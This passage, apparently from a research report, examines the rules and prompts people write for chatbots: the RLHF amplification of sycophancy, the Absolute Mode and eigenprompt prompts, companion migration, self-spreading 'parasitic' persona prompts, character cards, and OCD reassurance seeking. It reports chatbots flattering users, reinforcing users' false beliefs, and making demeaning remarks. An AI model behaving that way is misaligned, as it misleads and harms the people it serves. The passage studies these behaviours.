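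Raters can't mark an answer down for flattery they haven't noticed, whereas people who write a rule against flattery have noticed it, or at least read about it. This probably explains part of the difference between the two groups. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a theoretical model based on a similar idea, in which sycophancy can arise even if nobody rewards agreement, because people check an answer less carefully when it confirms what they already think.

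### How a small preference becomes a habit

Raters don't have to like flattery very much for training to produce a lot of it. Developers commonly turn people's choices between answers into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use in their analysis. Each answer has a reward, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

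P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If two answers have equal rewards, the probability that a rater chooses answer A is 50%. In general, A's reward minus the other answer's is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose A. Suppose two answers differ only in that one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 55% of the time. Its reward is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

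Training then makes high-reward answers more likely while keeping the model fairly close to where it started. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.2β), where β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. The table assumes that the model could give only these two answers and gave each half the time before training.

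| Strength of training (β) | Odds of flattery multiplied by | How often the model flatters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 20 | 55 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model flatters as often as raters chose flattery. At β = 10, it flatters 88% of the time, although 45% of the raters' choices went the other way. The result is the same whether all raters slightly prefer flattery or 55% of them always choose it and the rest never do. In the second case, the minority gets an answer it dislikes nearly every time and has good reason to write a rule against flattery. The majority's ratings and the minority's rules would then both be sincere, because they come from different people.

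The 55% is only an example, but real figures are not far from it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human preferences. The last two columns below leave out ties and apply the formula above.

| Collection | More agreeable answer preferred | Less agreeable answer preferred | Share for the more agreeable answer, without ties | Implied reward advantage |
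|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% | 0.10 |

These figures overstate the preference for flattery, because the agreeable answer is sometimes correct. Raters often strongly preferred it when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, results varied by dataset. The more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that human raters generally teach models to flatter. They point to a subtler risk, that a model could learn from many cases of deserved agreement that agreement itself is rewarded.

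A small advantage for flattery also matters only if nothing outweighs it. If an accurate answer scored 0.5 more than an inaccurate one, an accurate answer without flattery would still score 0.3 higher than a flattering falsehood. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the April update, saying that its main reward signal had restrained sycophancy until other changes weakened that signal. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement in the reward just enough to stop training from increasing it. In the two-answer example, the penalty would be 0.2.

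### Rating now, ruling in advance

The raters and the rule-writers could be different people, but one person can be both without contradicting herself. Dana, for example, might show a chatbot a business plan, get two replies, and pick the one that calls the plan bold and original over the one that begins with the costs she left out. That evening, she might type "Don't praise my ideas" into her settings.

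Dana's choice was about a single reply, but her rule is about every reply she will get, and praise is less useful when every idea receives it. Suppose half her ideas are good. If the chatbot praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, an idea it praises has an 80% chance of being good. If it praises everything, the chance is still 50%, so she may enjoy each compliment but can't learn from it which ideas are good. A Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues made the same complaint, writing "I'm not always correct" about a chatbot that kept conceding the argument.

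A compliment that is harmless in one reply becomes tiresome when it opens every reply, but a rater who compares two answers sees it only once. Dana may also know that she is easily flattered, in which case her rule is a commitment, like Carla's rule against long explanations.

This doesn't show that the rule is her real preference and the rating a mistake. It is easy to ask for criticism before receiving any, and people may write such rules partly because they like to think they can take it. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, yet participants in their own study were less satisfied with the assistant that stuck to the truth best. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) favors what people say they want, arguing that developers have made AI more honest by working against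 users' approval in the moment.

No experiment has yet had people write their own rule against flattery, use the chatbot for a few weeks without knowing whether the rule is on, and rate its replies. If they rated the replies lower with the rule on but still kept it, that would be good evidence that the rule was a commitment. If they deleted it, the rule would probably be closer to a wish about themselves.

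## How do shared prompts spread, and who writes them?

People who want a rule against flattery can copy somebody else's. In late April 2025, when GPT-4o was at its most flattering, a Reddit user called MrJaxendale wrote a prompt called Absolute Mode. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (2025) printed the full text as a workaround to use until OpenAI fixed the model. Most of the clauses in the roughly 140-word prompt imply a belief about why ChatGPT behaves as it does.

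| Clause | What it asks for | Belief it implies |
|---|---|---|
| "Eliminate emojis, filler, hype, soft asks" | No decoration, padding or hints that the user might like more help | These add nothing to an answer |
| "high-perception faculties despite reduced linguistic expression" | Treat a short or clumsy message as the work of a capable person | ChatGPT talks down to people who type briefly |
| "cognitive rebuilding, not tone matching" | Blunt, directive replies | The user's thinking needs repair |
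| "latent behaviors optimizing for engagement" | No cheering up, no prolonging the chat | OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep people talking |
| "Suppress corporate-aligned metrics" | Ignore satisfaction scores, "conversational flow tags" and the like | ChatGPT works to scores that serve the company |
| "Never mirror the user's present diction, mood, or affect" | The same tone for everybody | Mirroring is a way of winning people over |
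| "underlying cognitive tier, which exceeds surface language" | Address the user's intelligence and ignore their wording | The user is cleverer than they sound |
| "No questions, no offers, no suggestions" | The answer and nothing else | Questions exist to keep the conversation going |
| "Terminate each reply immediately" | Stop once the information is there | Closing lines are hooks |
| "restoration of independent, high-fidelity thinking" | Help the user think without assistance | Chatbots have weakened that ability |
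| "Model obsolescence by user self-sufficiency" | Help the user stop needing ChatGPT | The company would prefer dependence |

Anyone can check whether a reply contains emojis or ends with an offer, but the clause about metrics is harder to make sense of. Satisfaction scores do exist, such as the thumbs-up ratings behind the April update, but OpenAI uses them in training, before a conversation begins, so ChatGPT has no score to suppress as it writes. "Conversational flow tags" may not exist. "Emotional softening" is a way of writing rather than a metric, so ChatGPT can leave it out.

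The clause could still change the replies, because a prompt that reads like the configuration file of an unfriendly machine makes a friendly answer less likely. A user who then gets a curt reply may conclude that ChatGPT really had been optimizing for satisfaction scores, but the reply would probably be curt even if it hadn't. Asking ChatGPT doesn't settle the matter, because it can't observe OpenAI's motives. One person who recommended Absolute Mode on another forum had asked ChatGPT about its new friendliness, and it replied that the purpose was engagement, but it may have just given the answer the question suggested.

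MrJaxendale's suspicion was partly right, since OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to users' short-term approval. Approval is different from time spent chatting, but the teaser-style phrases that OpenAI later cut back tend to prolong a conversation.

More surprisingly, MrJaxendale never tells ChatGPT to correct the user, disagree or admit uncertainty, whereas nine of the eleven LessWrong prompts include a request for correction or disagreement. ChatGPT could obey every clause of Absolute Mode and still approve a terrible business plan. The ban on questions also stops it from asking what an ambiguous request means. In two clauses, MrJaxendale tells ChatGPT that the user is cleverer than their messages suggest, which is odd in a prompt against flattery.

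### Copies and rewrites

TechRadar credited the prompt to MrJaxendale, but other people who shared it sometimes said only that they had found it on Reddit. *Absolute Mode Directive*, a version on a site for prompt templates, links to a Reddit thread about "the prompt that makes ChatGPT go cold". The site had recorded only two runs of that version, so the number of places that carry a prompt is a poor guide to how many people use it.

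Other people rewrote Absolute Mode. avoidik (2025) posted two new versions on GitHub in *Prompts*. One keeps nearly every ban, including the one on satisfaction scores, but drops the line about making the model obsolete and calls the whole thing a "strict language detox". It renames the flow tags "flow indicators", which is no clearer. The other version is milder. It drops the metrics, bans only rhetorical questions, and asks for trade-offs and supporting reasons. It also tells the model to "Respect emotional reality" and allows emotional language where the user's psychological state calls for it. In March 2026 avoidik added separate rules against invented facts and sources, which Absolute Mode doesn't cover.

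*System Prompts*, a developer's personal collection, has a shorter version in bullet points. That version replaces the claim that the user is cleverer than they sound with the assumption that the user "can handle blunt, high-signal responses", which is more modest and probably closer to what most people who copied the prompt meant. *ChatGPT Absolute Mode Prompt* keeps little except the name. It describes ChatGPT as a "pure logic engine" and asks for step-by-step instructions, although the original forbids suggestions.

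All four rewrites keep the objection to padding and emotional cushioning. At least some of them change or drop the stranger parts about hidden metrics and the user's hidden intelligence. This suggests that people who edited the prompt mainly wanted plain answers and didn't need MrJaxendale's theory of the company, though four versions are too few to be sure.

Journalists edit prompts too. TechRadar's article also included a request by another Reddit user, TedHoliday, for ChatGPT to stop commenting on the quality of questions, but left out the swear words. Anyone who copied it from there passed on the request without most of the anger. Later, Tom's Guide's *I tried the 'Marshmallow Prompt'* offered its own prompt to reduce "excess fluff and generic filler", after its writer grew tired of ChatGPT acting as "therapist, cheerleader and personal hype-man". Some shared prompts aim instead to get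 past a model's safety limits.

An older prompt, the eigenprompt, spread on X in much the same way. It is named after the user eigenrobot, who posted several versions of their custom instructions in 2024. Gunderson (2025), in *Don't Worry About Formalities*, found that the October version had 7,700 bookmarks and two others had about 3,300 each. Users posted personalised variants, tried the prompt on several models, and learned to recognise the style it produced in other people's screenshots. When somebody shared Claude's advice on how to dance to electronic music, one user replied that they could "smell eigenprompt from a mile out".

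Like Absolute Mode, the eigenprompt rejects the polite, eager assistant, but the style it asks for is nearly the opposite of Absolute Mode's. It calls for slang, sarcasm and pushback, as in a group chat between friends. Gunderson reads it as an attempt to define a relationship with the model, and calls such prompts "algorithmic folklore" because they also reflect what users believe about how models work. For example, the eigenprompt tells the model to be dismissive of irritating requests, as if it could be irritated. Absolute Mode's reference to satisfaction scores also reflects a belief about how models work.

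Gunderson thinks that many people probably use the eigenprompt. Bookmarks are weak evidence for this, since a person can save a post and never open it again. Croissanthology gives some support in *Do you even have a system prompt?*, writing that people they knew who had a system prompt used either the eigenprompt or a few hasty paragraphs of their own. Popular prompts may also be more extreme than what their users want. "Don't compliment me" might satisfy many of the same people, but they would have little reason to post a screenshot of a slightly less flattering reply.

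### Keeping a companion the same

Unlike users of Absolute Mode, who want to remove a chatbot's personality, people with AI companions (chatbot personas they treat as friends or partners) often share instructions for preserving one. They need these because a new model can change a companion's manner overnight, as happened to many users when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025.

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) published the first large study of such a community, *My Boyfriend is AI*. They collected 1,506 of the highest-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community that then had more than 27,000 members, and used software to group them by theme. Posts about model updates and loss made up 16.7% of the sample, and 22.2% of those, or about 56 posts, were about ways to preserve a companion. Because the sample contains only top-ranked posts, it shows the advice that members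 liked and may miss advice that failed.

One member had the companion describe its own style in detail, saved the description, and pasted it into custom instructions whenever the replies began to drift. The member called this "voice DNA". It resembles a character card that the model writes about itself. Other members kept logs of important conversations, built custom GPTs, or retold the companion the story of their relationship after an update. But one user planned a document listing the companion's mood, health, hunger and sleep quality, with a random number for each, so that her personality would vary a little from day to day.

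*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied the same community after it had passed 75,000 members. The researchers analysed 41,867 posts and comments, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. A third of the Reddit discussion was about changes to the models or ways of coping with them. Most interviewees used "anchor words", familiar phrases they repeated to bring back the companion's old manner. Survey respondents reported doing more to steer their companions after a damaging update, and after joining a community where members shared what they knew. That fits the idea that these techniques pass from member to member, but the survey was small because the researchers had to discard most of the 502 responses as spam or as too poor to trust.

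Some users moved their companions to another company's model. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* (2026) found users advising each other on where to go, most often suggesting Claude. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that others tried to build their own versions of the model. *Rob and Lani's Companion / ChatGPT Migration Guide v1.8* explains how to gather a companion's data, set up the new platform, and test and adjust the result. It assumes that the companion already has custom instructions. Anthropic gives similar advice in *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, which suggests comparing the old and new models side by side before the old one is retired, and using project instructions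 and memory to teach the new one your preferences.

Users disagree about whether written instructions can preserve a companion. In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), many users distinguished the companion from the model and tried to transfer its "essence" to another model using character summaries, personality prompts and chat logs. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees moved a companion to Grok and found him much the same, "maybe a little less poetic". But a user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, said that a character recreated on another service would not feel like the same companion. One person campaigning for OpenAI to keep GPT-4o wrote of their companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui" (quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026).

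The campaigner wanted a particular model, which no custom instruction could express, so a collection of rules would leave that wish out. It would also leave out the strong preference of one of Lee and colleagues' interviewees, who wanted a companion chatbot to decide for himself how to behave. The interviewee encouraged him to define his own identity and was reluctant to control him.

### When a chatbot writes the rules

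A user pasted in "Voice DNA" as a rule, but the model wrote it, and it describes how the model already behaved. Several people in Lee and colleagues' study had developed their custom instructions with their companion, usually after its personality had emerged in conversation, and one had let the companion write them. Another said that many of the boundaries in the relationship had come from the companion. Yet r/MyBoyfriendIsAI requires members' posts to be at least 95% human-written outside designated threads, so its members evidently care who wrote the posts they read.

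People without companions do this too. *Transfer Your AI to Claude* is a shared prompt that gets ChatGPT to write down a user's style and preferences. Users are supposed to edit the draft "ruthlessly" before pasting it into Claude's settings, because "If it reads like a compliment, it's noise." Claude then interviews them and refines the rules. Even a list of preferences can contain flattery if a chatbot drafts it. A chatbot may also have helped write Absolute Mode, since language models often invent plausible technical terms like "conversational flow tags", but people invent them too.

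For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the LessWrong writer Lopez searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts for people who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Long conversations with these personas produced prompts, as well as manifestos about spirals, recursion and machine consciousness that the users posted online. Lopez calls a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot a "seed", and a longer file that lets one particular persona continue elsewhere a "spore". A spore serves much the same purpose as the files people use to move a companion. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, they produced the intended sort of persona about half the time.

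Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. This guess was based on little more than an impression of how much remained unread. Lopez also judged most of the relationships parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs. One commenter asked what data supported "most". Another thought the users might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings, which would make them misguided altruists rather than hosts to a parasite. Lopez replied that a persona can be parasitic even if its user consents or means well, and that many of these users were also motivated by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. A third commenter believed the ideas came from the humans and the model only amplified them.

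*Persona Parasitology*, a later reply, is more useful for understanding shared prompts in general. It argues that the pattern of text is what spreads, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could then be sincerely kind while the text that produces it spreads for another reason, such as getting people to post. A commenter on Lopez's post made a similar comparison with chain letters, which are short and tell the reader to make copies. The number of copies of a chain letter is much better evidence of how well it gets people to copy it than of whether they enjoyed reading it.

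Lopez noticed that some users were upset to find their own insights in other people's posts and thought somebody had stolen them. Lopez takes this as a sign that the themes had arisen separately in different conversations. If so, anyone collecting rules may find almost the same text from two people who never met, copied each other or wanted the same thing, because both talked to the same model.

### From the text to the person

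Copying makes users look more unanimous than they are. Suppose 100 people have Absolute Mode in their settings. All 100 copies forbid questions, but at most one of those people wrote that ban. The other 99 accepted a package of about a dozen clauses, perhaps because they hated emojis, and some may not have read as far as the ban on questions. Counting the copies as a single prompt would hide the fact that 99 people chose it, so it is better to count them as 100 votes for the prompt's general effect and to look for evidence about single clauses in people's edits. In avoidik's version, the ban covers only rhetorical questions, so someone probably considered that clause and decided that other questions were acceptable.

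AI authorship causes a deeper problem, because it removes one advantage that rules seemed to have over ratings as evidence. A person who writes a rule has to think of the wish and put it into words. If a chatbot drafts the rule, the person only has to approve it, much as a rater approves an answer. A user might approve a draft that begins "The user values rigorous, candid feedback" partly because it is flattering. The approval is still some evidence of what the user wants, especially if the user deleted other lines, but it could be affected by the same bias towards flattery that the rule may have been meant to correct.

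Copied rules can also change what their users like. Nottingham, a blogger, copied Croissanthology's system prompt and came to call the resulting chatbot a "Bayesian chaplain", consulting it five to ten times a day on technical and personal questions. Its replies were full of technical metaphors, and Nottingham's own writing soon was too. A writer Nottingham respects pointed this out and admitted to not immediately understanding many of the metaphors. Nottingham decided in about five seconds to keep the style. If Nottingham now wrote a rule asking for technical metaphors, it would express a sincere preference, but one partly picked up from somebody else's prompt.

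## What do people ask of the AI characters they create?

Unlike a shared prompt, which changes how a chatbot talks, a character card gives it a part to play. People who chat with a popular character usually didn't write its card, so the card is partly a set of rules and partly a short piece of fiction for strangers. This makes it harder to interpret than an instruction like "keep answers short".

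### The parts of a card

Character.AI is a site where users create characters for themselves and others to chat with. Creators must provide only a name and a greeting, which is the first thing the character says. They can add a tagline of up to 50 characters of text, a description of up to 500, and a definition of up to 32,000 for backstory, instructions and sample dialogue.

To find out whether all this text reaches the model, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, made 40 copies of one character, each with its age given as 21 in just one of four fields. When asked how old they were, 39 copies answered correctly and one refused. The researchers then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more ages they entered, the more likely the character was to give one that appeared nowhere on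 the card. Creators therefore can't rely on anything like the Model Spec's chain of command to settle contradictions within a card.

SillyTavern, a program for chatting with characters through a model of the user's choice, uses an open card format that hobbyists developed. According to *Character Cards as Community Evolved Persona Specification*, the card's text is stored in the image file of the character's portrait, so anyone who shares the picture also shares the character. The table shows a short card for the lighthouse keeper who distrusts visitors. The descriptions of most fields' effects come from SillyTavern's *Character Design*.

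| Field | Example text | What it does | How long it stays in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Marta Quill | Labels each of her messages | Always |
| Description | Keeps a lighthouse alone. Distrusts visitors because one stole her logbook. | Supplies facts | Always |
| Personality | Gruff, watchful, dry | Sums her up | Always |
| Scenario | A November night. The last ferry has gone and a storm is coming in. | Sets the scene | Always |
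| First message | Marta opens the door a crack and lifts her lantern. "Ferry's gone. What do you want?" | Sets the style and length of later replies | Until the chat grows too long |
| Sample dialogue | To a visitor who asks if she gets lonely: "Gulls talk plenty." | Shows how she speaks | Until the chat needs the space |
| Post-history instructions | Marta warms to visitors only if they help with the lamp. | Reinforces a trait after the conversation so far | Always |

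A fact that appears only in the sample dialogue can drop out of the model's context during a long chat. If the stolen logbook were mentioned only there, the model could lose the reason for Marta's distrust. AWR's *The JED+ format for character cards*, a guide from a community of card writers, therefore recommends keeping facts in the description and using sample dialogue only to teach style. Marta's first message is also rather short. SillyTavern recommends a long one because it makes very short replies less likely.

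Permanent text leaves less room for the conversation. In SillyTavern's example, an old model could take in 2,048 tokens, or fragments of words, at a time, so a 1,000-token card would use up about half its room. Current models have far more room, but JanitorAI's *The Basics*, a guide from another role-play site, still recommends keeping permanent text under 2,500 tokens because more would make the character forget the chat sooner.

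The second version of the open format also lets a card replace the user's system prompt. Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025) explains that a card's author can instead keep the user's prompt and add to it by inserting a placeholder. Someone who downloads Marta may therefore also import her author's rules for how the model should write.

### What people create on Character.AI

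*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) was the first large study of the site's characters. In October 2024 the site had more than 20 million monthly users, most of them aged 24 or younger. The site barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after the researchers had collected their data.

Between July 2024 and January 2025, their software visited the creators featured on the home page, then the accounts those creators followed, and so on. It took up to five characters at random from each creator, about three million in total. Lee and Joseph analysed the 2.1 million with English greetings of more than 50 letters.

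This method probably favours popular and active creators, and it misses private characters. A bug also lost nearly all of the 193,570 characters with long greetings. Lee and Joseph studied greetings because only 33% of characters had a long description and only 4% had a definition. The 4% figure may be too low because creators can hide their definitions, but many Character.AI cards are probably little more than an opening scene.

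Much of the site is fan fiction. Lee and Joseph used software to search greetings for names from known films, games, series and other fandoms, and found at least one in 53.8% of them. The share was 25.5% when they counted only greetings with a name of two or more words or several names from the same fandom. Even the higher figure could be too low, because people who checked a small sample in which the software had found no such names recognised a fandom in half of the characters. Kieserman and colleagues found fandom characters in 57% of a random sample.

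Lee and Joseph also used software to group greetings by theme. Human readers agreed with its labels 69% of the time, so the ranking of themes is more reliable than their exact shares. The most popular romances were between shy classmates who weren't yet a couple. Other greetings introduced husbands and boyfriends who ranged from supportive to abusive, arranged marriages to princes or mafia bosses, and a boyfriend who would rather play video games. Some let the user play a transgender person coming out, or an autistic person whose partner comforts them. Other characters were therapists, and a few "characters" were notices advertising their creators' social media accounts.

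The user gets the weaker role more often than the stronger one. Two graduate students who didn't know the purpose of the exercise each read 300 greetings. They judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of cases and more powerful in 16.8%. They judged the user more feminine than the others in 33.3% of cases and less feminine in 9.7%.

Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.8 million AI characters in 2025 and classified two smaller samples, partly by hand and partly with a language model. One sample was random, and the other combined the most upvoted characters with those that had the most messages.

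| Feature of the card | Random sample (1,000) | Most popular (1,468) |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up or suggests an intimate relationship | 51% | 63% |
| Unequal power | 16% | 26% |
| Violence or abuse | 12% | 22% |
| Jealous, obsessive or controlling attachment | 9% | 18% |
| Character from an existing fandom | 57% | 39% |

Romance, inequality and violence are more common among the popular characters. Users may prefer these themes, but popularity also depends on what the site displays, and one person who chats for hours adds many messages to a character's total. The figures describe what creators wrote. Neither research team observed any chats, and Kieserman and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how closely a character's behaviour follows its card.

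*Caught in a Mafia Romance* uses 2,078 Reddit posts as its evidence from actual users. Some posters wanted to feel loved or cared for. Others used characters to get past writer's block, and liked not knowing exactly what the character would say. One poster rehearsed situations that had triggered mental health episodes. Some complained that characters turned romantic without being asked, including a character that proposed marriage after a single compliment. More complained that the site's filters interrupted romantic or sexual scenes. Both groups wanted more control over where the story went.

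### Rules for the model behind the character

Role-players try to get some of that control by adding rules about how the model should write, whichever character it is playing. The evidence comes from guides and prompts that enthusiasts share, so it shows what experienced role-players care about, and they are a small and unusually committed group.

Many users forbid the model to write their part. One prompt in *Welcome to the Rat Nest*, a shared collection, bans the model from speaking, thinking or acting as the user. *My Alt Tag profile* repeats this rule several times, on the grounds that models need "consistent reminders". Without the rule, the model might write that Marta's visitor, whom the user plays, bursts into tears and confesses to stealing the logbook, and the user would lose the chance to decide who the visitor is.

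Models speak and act for the user because they continue the text in front of them, and a story normally includes every character's lines. AWR's guide warns that even one sentence like "You enter the coffee shop" in a greeting makes the model extremely likely to act for the user. It suggests describing what the character sees instead. *Text generation AI InfoDump*, a guide for JanitorAI users, also blames greetings that dictate what the user does. It says the instruction "Don't speak for user" often backfires, and recommends telling the model which characters to narrate. SillyTavern also says models follow instructions about what to do more easily than instructions about what not to do. One of the Reddit users who wrote rules against flattery had the same theory.

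Popular Character.AI greetings often break this rule. One begins "You wake up in a rustic bed". AWR's writers used to tolerate such lines on that site because the lines seemed to do less harm there. This convention may partly explain why users so often get the weaker role. A greeting has to start a story in a few sentences, and the quickest way is to put "you" in trouble.

Another common rule is to stay in character. *My Alt Tag profile* allows a cynic to soften through meaningful experiences, but not "because the AI defaulted to romance in message 3". The rule preserves suspense, since winning a character's trust means little if the character trusts everyone. AWR's template has users describe how a character behaves when safe, alone or cornered, and what they fear, which gives the model a basis for keeping the character consistent.

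Role-players also want characters who can refuse, dislike the user or let things go badly. They call the opposite tendency "positivity bias". The *Rat Nest* prompt forbids it by name, and *Statuo's Guide to Getting More Out of Your Bot Chats* has a section on it. *welcome :3*, a collection of ready-made settings, includes a "Friction Mode" that makes characters "slower to agree, harder to impress" and less inclined to talk like therapists. Without some resistance, a villain may apologise as soon as the hero objects, and the user's choices no longer matter much.

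The bans on stock phrases protect the quality of the prose. The *Rat Nest* prompt gives "shivers down your spine" and "couldn't help but" as examples. With one type of software, a SillyTavern command can also block chosen phrases instead of asking the model to avoid them. Branwen (2025) found similar habits when testing Gemini 3 on a very short story about an aunt who becomes Ming the Merciless, the villain from Flash Gordon. One draft described her transformation as "not biological; it was geological". Branwen banned such constructions in a general-purpose system prompt, and one of the LessWrong prompts bans much the same pattern.

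### Correcting a companion

Users also correct characters mid-conversation. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied what people do when an AI companion says something they find discriminatory. They chose 77 complaints from seven social media platforms, then interviewed 20 experienced users from six countries and asked them to try correcting a biased companion while explaining their thinking. Of the 77 complaints, 48 involved misogyny and 30 bias against LGBTQ+ people. Others were about appearance, disability, race or class. The researchers picked detailed, widely discussed complaints, so these numbers don't show how often companions make such remarks.

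Users' explanations for a remark influenced how they responded to it. All 20 users sometimes thought of the companion as a baby that they could teach and other people could corrupt. Seventeen also saw it as a machine with bad training data, and 11 as a "cosplayer" acting out a prejudiced role.

| What users did | What they reported |
|---|---|
| Deleted, regenerated or rewrote the reply | Helped for a while, but the remarks came back |
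| Gave it a low rating | One rating might do little, but many could help |
| Explained why the remark was wrong | Often lasted longer, but took patience |
| Spoke gently and appealed to its feelings | Often lasted longer |
| Got angry | Sometimes worked, but could leave the user exhausted |
| Changed the character's settings | Made such remarks less likely, though earlier chat could still bring them back |
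| Stepped out of the story with a note in brackets | Usually got a quick apology, but the character's bias remained |

These are users' impressions, and Fan and colleagues didn't test whether the methods work. Some of what looks like successful teaching may be the model's tendency to agree. One user said that a companion argued at first but gradually gave in until it fully shared the user's view, "unlike some stubborn people". Another noticed that a companion had become gentler over many conversations but would still make discriminatory remarks to a new account. This suggests that the improvement came from the text of the earlier conversations and that the underlying model hadn't changed.

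Of these seven methods, only changing the settings leaves a rule on the card. Someone who spends months teaching a companion to respect women may never write "respects women" in its description, so a collection of cards would not show one of the things the user most clearly wanted.

### Fictional wishes and real ones

Alice the Bully was among the ten most-used characters in Lee and Joseph's data, with 259 million interactions. Her greeting begins "Get out of my way, you dweeb." Few of the people who chatted with her would want an assistant to talk to them that way when they ask for help with a tax form, so her popularity is weak evidence of how people want AI to behave in general. Fan fiction characters are even weaker evidence. Sukuna, with 333 million interactions, greets people with "Bow down before me, you fool" because he is a villain in the series *Jujutsu Kaisen* and a polite Sukuna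 would be a bad imitation.

One of Fan and colleagues' interviewees said that when a character's remarks made them uncomfortable, they changed its settings, perhaps to make it a gentleman. But if they had chosen to talk to a playboy, they generally didn't mind some prejudice and found it "fitting for the character". Another interviewee wasn't sure whether to teach a male character from ancient China about gender equality.

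The rule against writing the user's lines shows that people can give up control in the story while keeping it over the software. Someone might play Marta's prisoner, locked in the lamp room with no say in anything, and still insist on choosing every word the prisoner speaks. Marta has all the power in the story, but the user can rewrite a reply, add a note in brackets or close the window. A card that makes the user powerless in the story is therefore poor evidence that its author wants a domineering chatbot.

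A remark made in fiction can still hurt, though. One of Fan and colleagues' interviewees enjoyed playing a rich man until a wealthy character who loved him spoke harshly about the poor. "After all, I am that poor person", he said. Another interviewee went to a companion for comfort right after being bullied. It mocked her weight as her classmates did, which might have suited a revenge story but wasn't what she had come for.

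*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence on whether cruel characters are good for people. The researchers interviewed 16 users of role-play companions, then had 102 people chat for a week on an imitation of Character.AI. The characters were the researchers' versions of popular ones, with backstories by GPT-5 and replies by GPT-4.1. The researchers divided participants into four groups by their levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

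People's mood improved after chatting with mentors and supportive friends in all four groups. It also rose on average with hostile or challenging characters, by 0.19 to 1.17 points on an emoji scale. Results for romantic companions were mixed, with a slight fall in mood in the most distressed group. Some groups had only 10 or 12 members, several of the changes could be due to chance, and there was no control group. Still, the results give no sign that talking to an antagonist usually worsens people's mood. But one interviewee who had turned to companions to vent said that a harsh character's replies "fueled" their anger, stayed in their head and made them blunter with other people.

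Dark content was also a poor indicator of who was struggling. A safety filter, whose results the researchers checked, flagged 24% of exchanges in the healthiest group and 6% to 11% in the other groups, mostly for violence or harassment. In one exchange flagged as harassment, a participant and a Spider-Man character called the rich "fat cats".

Some cards do express real wishes. "Affectionate, asks about my day" might describe a minor character in a novel, or it might be what a lonely person wants that evening. People who try to preserve a companion when its model changes want the character's manner itself. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the wording alone, just as they couldn't with Ana, Ben and Carla. A more direct test would compare people's characters with the custom instructions the same people give to an ordinary assistant, but none of these studies did that.

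Cards are better evidence when the text is about the model's behaviour instead of the character's. "Marta distrusts visitors" reveals almost nothing about what her author wants from AI, but "Never write the visitor's lines" is a sincere request about how the software should behave, and so is a ban on "shivers down your spine". Role-players' complaints about positivity bias also support the complaints about flattery in custom instructions, because role-players use chatbots for a very different purpose and still find them too agreeable. The two groups want somewhat different remedies. Marta can be stubborn and completely wrong and still make a good scene, but someone who asks an assistant to push back wants it to have a good reason.

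## What rules do people write to protect their own wellbeing?

Some people want a chatbot to refuse them something they expect to ask for. The clearest examples involve obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Someone with OCD has unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and feels driven to relieve the distress through repeated behaviours (compulsions). Compulsions include washing, checking and asking for reassurance, which a chatbot will give at any hour.

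### Why reassurance makes OCD worse

Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, give the example of Erik, a patient who fears catching HIV from a door handle. Suppose Erik asks ChatGPT, which correctly tells him that HIV doesn't spread that way. He feels better, and the relief makes him more likely to ask next time, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. The doubt soon comes back in a slightly different form, such as whether a cut on his finger changes the answer. Jordan Karr, a psychologist who treats OCD, writes that one of the most convincing thoughts the disorder produces is "What if this time the reassurance sticks?"

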